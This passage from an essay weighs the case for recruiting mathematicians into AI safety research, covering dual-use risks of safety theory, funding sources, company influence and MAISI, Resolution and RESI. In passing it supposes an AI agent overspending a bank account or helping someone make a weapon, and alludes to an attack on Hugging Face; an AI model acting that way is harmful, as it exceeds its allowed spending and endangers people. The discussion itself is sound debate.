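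alkjash concedes that mathematicians have been steering AI progress for a long time. They worked with AI companies on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, which probably helped to make current models so strong at mathematics. To encourage colleagues, alkjash compares AI safety to the Second World War, in which mathematicians made essential contributions to the atomic bomb, cryptography, ballistics and game theory. As that list suggests, mathematicians can make a huge difference without making the world safer.

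Safety theory could also help companies build more capable systems. Resolution wants to understand learning well enough to shape what models learn. If a theory helped the payments company choose examples that teach an agent to recognise forged invoices, the company might also use it to find the examples that teach other skills fastest. An impossibility theorem, or better safeguards on the bank account, would be much less useful for building a stronger model. The danger depends on the topic, and mathematicians can consider that when choosing one.

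Even a result useful only for safety can lead companies to release stronger systems sooner. RESI's founders point out that safety concerns already delay the release of frontier models, and they expect companies to adopt methods that give more assurance without making the models less useful. If a company releases a model because of a safety guarantee, people are safer only if the guarantee covers the dangers that matter. A proof that an agent can't overspend, for example, wouldn't stop it from helping someone make a weapon.

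These possibilities affect Gowers's calculation. If recruiting mathematicians raised the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of deaths would rise by over eight million. This figure and Gowers's are both guesses, and the case for recruiting depends on the difference between them.

Mathematicians who join AI companies may also drift into ordinary product work. Tsimerman wants to help prove that systems of many AI agents will not act in unintended ways, according to an interview that Gamburd cites. Such proofs could prevent another Hugging Face attack, but they would also make it easier to sell large teams of agents, so safety work is sometimes hard to distinguish from product work. Visitors to MAISI are more independent than company employees because they can return to their universities after a semester, but nearby AI companies can try to recruit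 them during their stay.

Gamburd takes no side between Tsimerman and the mathematicians who call for a boycott of AI companies. His essay is mostly about mathematics, and he argues that the companies need mathematicians to accept that a result counts. He wants mathematicians to cooperate publicly with whichever company behaves better, for instance by not training models on users' unpublished work and not racing those users to publish. He warns that this will work only if the companies compete and none of them captures the mathematicians.

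Outside mathematicians could try something similar with safety by refusing to endorse a company's guarantee until they can examine the evidence for it. They would have less leverage, though, because OpenAI needed mathematicians to recognise its proof as mathematics, but it can sell a model without their approval unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on it.

A company can also limit an agenda without paying anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI. Its members, who include Gowers, are unpaid and may publish their advice. But Gamburd quotes the company as saying that the group will not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its own progress in mathematics, and the pace of progress may be the most important subject for people worried about extinction.

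Coefficient Giving funds both MAISI and Resolution, so one foundation's judgement of what is promising also affects a large part of this work. According to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, an enormous amount of money may follow from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's public share sale. alkjash cites projections that yearly funding for safety research will rise about tenfold, and thinks mathematicians may soon get this money more easily than grants from the US National Science Foundation.

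Donors who made their money from AI companies might prefer research that makes AI safe enough to sell over research that suggests it should not be built. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that anyone has distorted the work. RESI, for example, is looking for impossibility results, some of which AI companies might find very unwelcome. Before accepting an offer, a mathematician could reasonably ask who chooses the problems, who can delay publication, and whether the funding would continue after such a result.
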